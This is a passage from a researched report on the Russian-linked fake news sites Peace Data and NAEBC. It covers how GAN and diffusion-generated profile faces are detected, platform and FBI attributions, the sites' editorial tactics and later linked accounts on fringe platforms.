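Yang and colleagues then applied the test to 254,275 active accounts sampled on 1 June 2023. It flagged 1,181. Two of the researchers inspected these by hand and agreed that 54 were highly likely to have GAN faces, or 113 counting those rated only likely. That is 0.021 to 0.044 percent of the sample, which suggests roughly 8,500 to 17,900 such accounts are active on a given day. The researchers call this estimate a lower bound because their test misses heavily stretched or tilted pictures, as well as faces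 from other kinds of image model.

More than nine in ten of the flagged accounts failed the manual check, mainly because synthetic faces are rare. At the same prevalence, between 210 and 440 of every million accounts would have one. If all the others showed real faces and a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would flag about 10,000 real faces. Even if it also caught every synthetic face, between 96 and 98 percent of its flags would be false, and a platform that suspended every flagged account would mostly be suspending real people.

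Ricker and colleagues set out to build a more precise detector. They discarded pictures without a sufficiently large face, then used a neural network trained on real portraits and 10,000 images from thispersondoesnotexist.com. Before training, they uploaded the images to Twitter and downloaded them again, because the platform resizes and compresses pictures. Twitter's processing lowered one existing detector's score from 1.00 to 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of real from generated images. The new detector scored 0.9998.

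The detector identified 7,723 of 14,989,385 profile pictures from March 2023 as generated, or 0.052 percent. The researchers estimated that it missed about 3 percent of generated faces and that 1.4 percent of its alarms were false, which would mean roughly 108 false alarms, or about seven per million profiles. They also found 440 generated pictures that the eye test would have missed because the faces were out of position. Their estimate covers only one family of generator, so it also leaves out faces from newer models.

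More than half of the accounts they found were under three months old. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52 percent of them, compared with 5 percent of a random sample of other accounts. Many belonged to large spam networks. Of 1,000 still active in early 2024, 36 percent posted mainly about politics and 33 percent about finance, mostly cryptocurrency.

A synthetic portrait does not prove that its owner is deceiving anyone. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC, 2024) noted that real users also adopt such pictures to hide their identities for personal security. Investigators therefore need to look at what an account does, and Graphika had far more evidence about Peace Data than the six faces.

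### From fixed eyes to new image models

Moving the face within the picture was one way around the eye test. Unheard Voice, an investigation by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, found personas whose portraits combined generated faces with parts of real photographs. One portrait placed a generated face on a man's body from a 2012 blog post about business clothing, in front of a view from the University of Baghdad. A reverse image search found the body and the background but not the face. The analysts had to crop and center the face before overlaying it on four known GAN portraits, and the eyes then aligned almost exactly. Graphika thought making these composites was too laborious for a large operation at the time.

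Newer image models removed the need for such work. Diffusion models start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written description. They can show a person from any angle, in a believable room and wearing glasses whose two sides match, and they don't put the eyes in the same position in every image. An operator can now describe the editor he wants, while Peace Data's operators had to use whatever faces their software generated.

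In a campaign by the Israeli marketing firm STOIC, more than 100 accounts used lifelike portraits of this kind. DFRLab found the same invented man, with small variations, on several accounts and suspected that the portraits were made with the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney produces four images at a time, so three similar faces might mean that a fourth account was still undiscovered. Comparing portraits could therefore still connect accounts, even without eyes in a fixed position. Another network, which supported a pro-Russian party in Moldova, carelessly left the DALL-E 2 watermark in the corner of its profile pictures.

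In 2025 DFRLab still listed overly smooth skin, inconsistent patterns in fabric, misspelled lettering and badly drawn hands as signs of a generated image. It also noted that image models were improving at hands and text, so such a list soon goes out of date.

Better tools have not always led to better personas. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a Graphika review of nine operations, found that operators had handed much of the work of creating personas to AI tools. The results were cheap and plentiful but often poor, and few real users engaged with them. Spamouflage was still using GAN faces, and in late 2022 Graphika saw it promote videos with AI-generated news anchors. Graphika also reported that some accounts in another network accidentally posted the instructions their operators had given a language model.

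Peace Data's editors had one portrait each and almost no background, but some operators now develop their fake personas more fully. In March 2026, Meta announced that it had disrupted an Iran-linked network on Instagram whose personas included a political scientist, a women's rights activist and a satirical cartoonist. Each had a detailed life story, and the operators used multiple AI-generated photographs to make them credible, according to The Record (2026). The operators used these personas to befriend Americans before raising politics.

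A second Iran-based network, which Meta described in August, used methods closer to Peace Data's. Its operators posed as American students, activists and graphic designers and wrote to politicians and news outlets proposing collaborations. None accepted, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram meme accounts. Meta told Axios that it now finds AI in nearly every influence network it disrupts.

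AI companies can sometimes see operators creating fake personas. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, whose users invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer critical of the United States. The same users asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help polishing their internal work reports. These requests gave OpenAI's investigators more information than a portrait could have. Companies can see such requests only when operators use their services, so a developer has no such record if someone runs its openly available model on a private computer.

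Platforms mostly rely on evidence other than the content itself. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that the company's detection relies on behavior and technical indicators, which should work "regardless of how convincing" the AI-generated content has become. Meta's takedowns give this some support, but the company can count only the networks it has caught. It had not yet seen hostile operators extensively use AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks on their own, and it expected the defenders' advantage to be temporary.

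## The right-wing twin site and the evidence on who ran both

On 1 October 2020, a month after Peace Data was exposed, Reuters and Graphika revealed a second fake news site, the Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens (NAEBC). It was built in much the same way as Peace Data but aimed at right-wing readers. Reuters had alerted Graphika to the site, and Graphika's researchers concluded that the two sites appeared to be halves of one operation.

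### A newsroom for the far right

The operators registered NAEBC's website on 23 June and posted their first articles on 2 July. They presented it as a conservative outlet based in Hungary, although two of its supposed editors lived in Amsterdam. Graphika counted 53 articles about the United States up to 25 September and none about Hungary or the Netherlands. The articles focused on racial violence and always portrayed minorities and liberals negatively. Two commissioned articles sided with Kyle Rittenhouse, the teenager charged with fatally shooting two protesters in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and one called him a "folk hero".

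The staff consisted of five personas: Alan, Niels, Nora, Alex and Leopold, or Leo. Graphika found portraits that appeared to be GAN-generated for Alex, Niels and Nora, and no portraits for the other two. One of Leo's profile pictures showed Thor's hammer surrounded by runes, symbols popular with far-right extremists. Alan claimed that Twitter and Facebook had permanently banned him, presumably to win sympathy from users who had really lost their accounts.

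Mainly on Gab and Parler, social networks that right-wing Americans favored for their light moderation, the personas invited bloggers to write for the site. Stubbs (2020), in *Russian group created fake news outlet to target voters*, identified three contributors in the United States, two established authors and one amateur. NAEBC paid them $50 to $75 per article.

It also gave them closer direction than most of Peace Data's writers described. In late August someone writing as Nora Berka, the assistant editor, asked for an article on calls to defund the police. The writer was to ask how Americans could protect themselves without police, and to mention rising gun purchases and recent shootings. Berka also wanted the article to mention that many Democrats supported defunding and might win the election. Graphika found that one published article used three of the four lines of argument the editors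 had suggested for it.

### How the two sites compare

| | Peace Data | NAEBC |
|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | left-wing Americans and Britons; Arabic speakers | right-wing and far-right Americans |
| Main platforms | Facebook and Twitter | Gab and Parler |
| Followers | about 14,000 on Facebook, 3,000 on Twitter | about 14,000 on Parler, 3,000 on Gab |
| Donald Trump | hostile | supportive |
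| Joe Biden and Kamala Harris | hostile, as too right-wing | hostile, as a left-wing danger |
| Source of articles | first copied, later mostly commissioned | first its own, later copied and commissioned |

The matching follower counts are a coincidence, and NAEBC's is inflated. The Parler figure adds the main account's followers, about 4,000, to those of the personas, so it double-counts anyone who followed more than one. The Parler accounts also followed 22,000 others, which suggests that many of their followers were following back. On Twitter, NAEBC had 191 followers in late August.

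Axios' *Russia eyes far-right U.S. social media networks* describes the move to such small platforms as a possible sign that the methods of 2016 were becoming less effective. The timing only partly supports this. NAEBC's operators opened their first Gab and Parler accounts in the second half of July, alongside their Twitter accounts, so they were probably seeking a particular audience from the start. Their activity in the week of 24 August looks more like a retreat, because they created six accounts, all on Gab and Parler, at about the time Twitter and LinkedIn were removing the operation's accounts.

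The two sites also obtained their articles in a different order. NAEBC's operators apparently wrote all 21 July articles themselves. After posting nothing new for about ten days, they relied almost entirely on freelancers and other websites, including the Russian state outlet RT. Graphika suggested that separate teams may have run the sites, or that one team may have turned to NAEBC once Peace Data had enough freelancers to keep it going.

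### What the companies and the FBI disclosed

The most specific public statement about who ran Peace Data came from Facebook, which said that the activity originated in Russia and that its investigators had found links to "individuals associated with past activity" by the IRA. Facebook did not claim that the IRA itself was running Peace Data in 2020 or that these people still worked there, and it did not disclose what the links were. Outsiders could see only that the Arabic page's settings listed managers in Romania and Tunisia, and Facebook said that the operators had tried to hide their identities.

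Twitter said it could "reliably attribute" the outlet to "Russian state actors", a difference in wording that Slate pointed out. Twitter's wording is less specific about the organization but ties the outlet more directly to the Russian state, since the IRA was formally a private company. The two companies did not discover the operation independently, because both investigated after a tip from the FBI. The FBI did not publish its information with the takedown.

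The first public attribution of NAEBC came from two anonymous sources familiar with an FBI investigation, who told Reuters that people associated with the IRA ran the site. The FBI declined to comment. NAEBC is not among the six networks in Facebook's *September 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), probably because the company had stopped the operators' one attempt to create an account and had no network to remove. Facebook later linked NAEBC to people associated with the IRA's past activity, the same wording it had used for Peace Data.

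### The family likeness

Graphika's researchers acknowledged that public evidence was not enough to establish who ran NAEBC, and based their case on its "strong family likeness" to Peace Data. Both outlets claimed to be European but wrote mostly about the United States, paid freelancers who did not know who employed them, and gave their editors generated faces and LinkedIn profiles. NAEBC also followed Peace Data in choosing names that began with "Al", in its case Alan and Alex.

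Some of these similarities prove little. Anyone could obtain a GAN portrait, and its eyes would line up with those in Peace Data's portraits regardless of who made it. The IRA was also not alone in recruiting writers. In September 2020, Facebook removed an IRA-linked network that recruited people to write for a supposed Turkish think tank. It also removed a network linked to people associated with Russian intelligence services, which used personas posing as editors to solicit articles.

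The combination is harder to dismiss, particularly given the dates. NAEBC had its name and personas by July and was publishing freelancers' work by mid-August, before anyone had publicly exposed Peace Data, so its operators could not have copied the methods from press coverage.

Errors in NAEBC's early articles also suggested that the writers were Russian speakers. They misplaced "a" and "the", which have no equivalent in Russian, and wrote phrases such as "put them in restrains". Graphika had seen the same errors in earlier IRA operations. Speakers of several other languages make them too, so this is supporting evidence at most.

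The names are a more unusual clue. Said aloud, "Peace Data" sounds like a Russian obscenity meaning "fucking awesome", while NAEBC resembles a vulgar Russian word for a scam. NAEBC's main page carried the warning "Don't get yourself fooled." The IRA-linked network in Ghana exposed in March 2020 was called EBLA, which matches a third Russian obscenity.

Graphika saw the original headline of Peace Data's farewell article, "Fucking awesome", as apparent confirmation of the pun, though the operators may only have been repeating a joke that others made after the exposure. Still, three such names within a year are unlikely to be a coincidence. They suggest that Russian speakers chose the names, but they don't show who employed those people.

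Peace Data's operators denied the accusations in a statement, calling them "an ugly lie", according to VPNOverview, and blaming corporate media and their "puppet masters". They said they stayed anonymous because the site exposed rich and powerful people who would go to great lengths to stop it, adding, "Not all heroes wear masks, but some are required to do so." Leo had already given a similar excuse on Parler, describing NAEBC's staff as a group of friends who stayed anonymous "because of the EU laws".

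Fear of retaliation could explain why the operators used pseudonyms, but not why they gave imaginary editors faces and careers and presented them to their own writers as real colleagues. When Reuters asked about NAEBC's links to Russia, the person using Nora Berka's name replied, "I have no idea what does NAEBC have to do with it," and declined to speak by phone or video. References to NAEBC began disappearing from the personas' profiles within hours of Reuters' first contact, on 28 September. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told Reuters that he knew nothing about either site and that the Russian state did not engage in such activity, a denial that answers Twitter's accusation more directly than Facebook's.

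### What the operators wanted

Nimmo and colleagues inferred that Peace Data's operators wanted to build a left-wing audience and steer it away from Biden, as the IRA had tried to do with Hillary Clinton's potential supporters in 2016. The comparison has some documentary support. According to the 2018 US indictment, the IRA had told its employees to criticize Clinton and the other candidates, except Bernie Sanders and Trump. The New York Times reported that a Peace Data operator expressed a preference for Sanders in a 2020 email to a freelancer. The Facebook groups where the persona Alex Lacusta posted also fit that strategy.

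If the same people ran NAEBC and Peace Data, NAEBC strengthens the inference that Peace Data aimed to hurt Biden. The two sites took opposite positions on Trump, but both attacked Biden and Harris. Peace Data's hostility to Trump is not strong evidence against that aim, since a left-wing site that didn't criticize Trump would have looked odd.

Several facts suggest the election was not the site's main purpose. Few of Peace Data's English articles were mainly about it, and the operators also published in Arabic, mostly for people who could not vote in the United States. Their attacks on French policy in Africa may have served a separate interest, because Prigozhin had his own network there. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Escalates Sanctions Against the Russian Government's Attempts to Influence U.S. Elections* (2021) announced sanctions on that network.

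Facebook and Twitter announced the removal nine weeks before the vote, so nobody knows whether the operators would have focused more on the election as it approached. They may have been gathering readers first, or they may have had broader aims. Few election articles would be expected in either case, so the low number doesn't show which is true.

Graphika conceded in October that the evidence could not prove the operators' exact intentions. The Daily Beast was also unsure what the operators hoped to gain by placing criticism of Biden, Harris and Trump in left-wing magazines that already published plenty of it. The evidence shows that they sought out left-wing voters and gave them reasons to distrust Biden, but not that they built the site for this purpose.

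US intelligence agencies took a firmer view of Russia's efforts as a whole. In the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (March 2021), they judged with high confidence that President Putin had authorized operations to denigrate Biden, support Trump and worsen divisions in the United States. They also judged that the IRA, which they called by its newer name, Lakhta Internet Research, probably received tasks and strategic direction from the Kremlin. The IRA had used personas, "news websites, and US persons" to deliver tailored material to particular groups of Americans. After Biden became the presumptive Democratic nominee in April 2020, it pushed stories against him and in favor of Trump.

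The council named neither Peace Data nor NAEBC. Its description of pro-Trump stories fits NAEBC much better than Peace Data. Peace Data is closer to another of the council's findings, that Russian influence actors sometimes tried to discourage left-leaning Americans from voting by suggesting that neither candidate was preferable. But the council attributed that tactic to Russian actors in general, not specifically to Lakhta Internet Research.

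The public version also leaves out the supporting intelligence. The agencies may have relied partly on these same two sites when they wrote about news websites and US contributors, so their judgment cannot count as independent confirmation of who ran the sites. They did not assess whether any of the operations affected the election result.

### The accounts that stayed online

NAEBC's website went offline, but Gab and Parler had taken no action against its accounts by 1 October 2020. Graphika later traced another campaign to the same operators. It ran on Patriots.win, a successor to a pro-Trump forum that Reddit had banned. Menn (2021) reported that the campaign used at least 20 accounts, 19 of them created within three hours on 5 November, two days after the election. The accounts spread false claims of vote rigging and posted cartoons attacking Biden.

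Graphika's *Posing as Patriots* (2021) linked accounts on Patriots.win to NAEBC with medium confidence. These accounts and known NAEBC accounts on Gab had repeatedly posted the same unique material within minutes, sometimes seconds, of each other. The two groups took turns posting first, which made it unlikely that unconnected operators were copying each other. Reuters found identical posts on both sites but could not independently establish that the same people had made them. Jack Stubbs, who had reported the original NAEBC story for Reuters, was by then Graphika's director of investigations.

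Before the 2022 midterm elections, the network published cartoons against Democratic candidates in Pennsylvania, Georgia, New York and Ohio, according to Graphika's findings quoted by The Daily Cartoonist. One was a racist caricature of Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia. KTVZ reported that few real users responded to the cartoons.

In December 2022, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Bad Reputation* described 35 accounts on Gab, Gettr, Parler and Truth Social, including some that earlier investigations had already exposed. The accounts also tried to weaken support for Ukraine. They mostly reached a closed circle of overlapping followers, but real users sometimes spread their material to large audiences on mainstream platforms. The researchers now had high confidence that the accounts were linked to NAEBC's operators, based on technical evidence as well as behavior and content.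 That confidence did not cover the further link to the IRA, which still rested on Meta's attribution and the reported view of US law enforcement.

Later US sanctions targeted Project Lakhta, the wider influence effort to which the IRA belonged. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets the Kremlin's Continued Malign Political Influence Operations in the U.S* (2022) describes the project as funded by Prigozhin, with expenses in the tens of millions of dollars. A few months earlier, the Treasury's sanctions office had blocked the US property of Darya Dugina under an order against election interference (OFAC, 2022). Dugina was chief editor of United World International, a website that Project Lakhta had developed in 2020, and had sought outside contributors to write for it.
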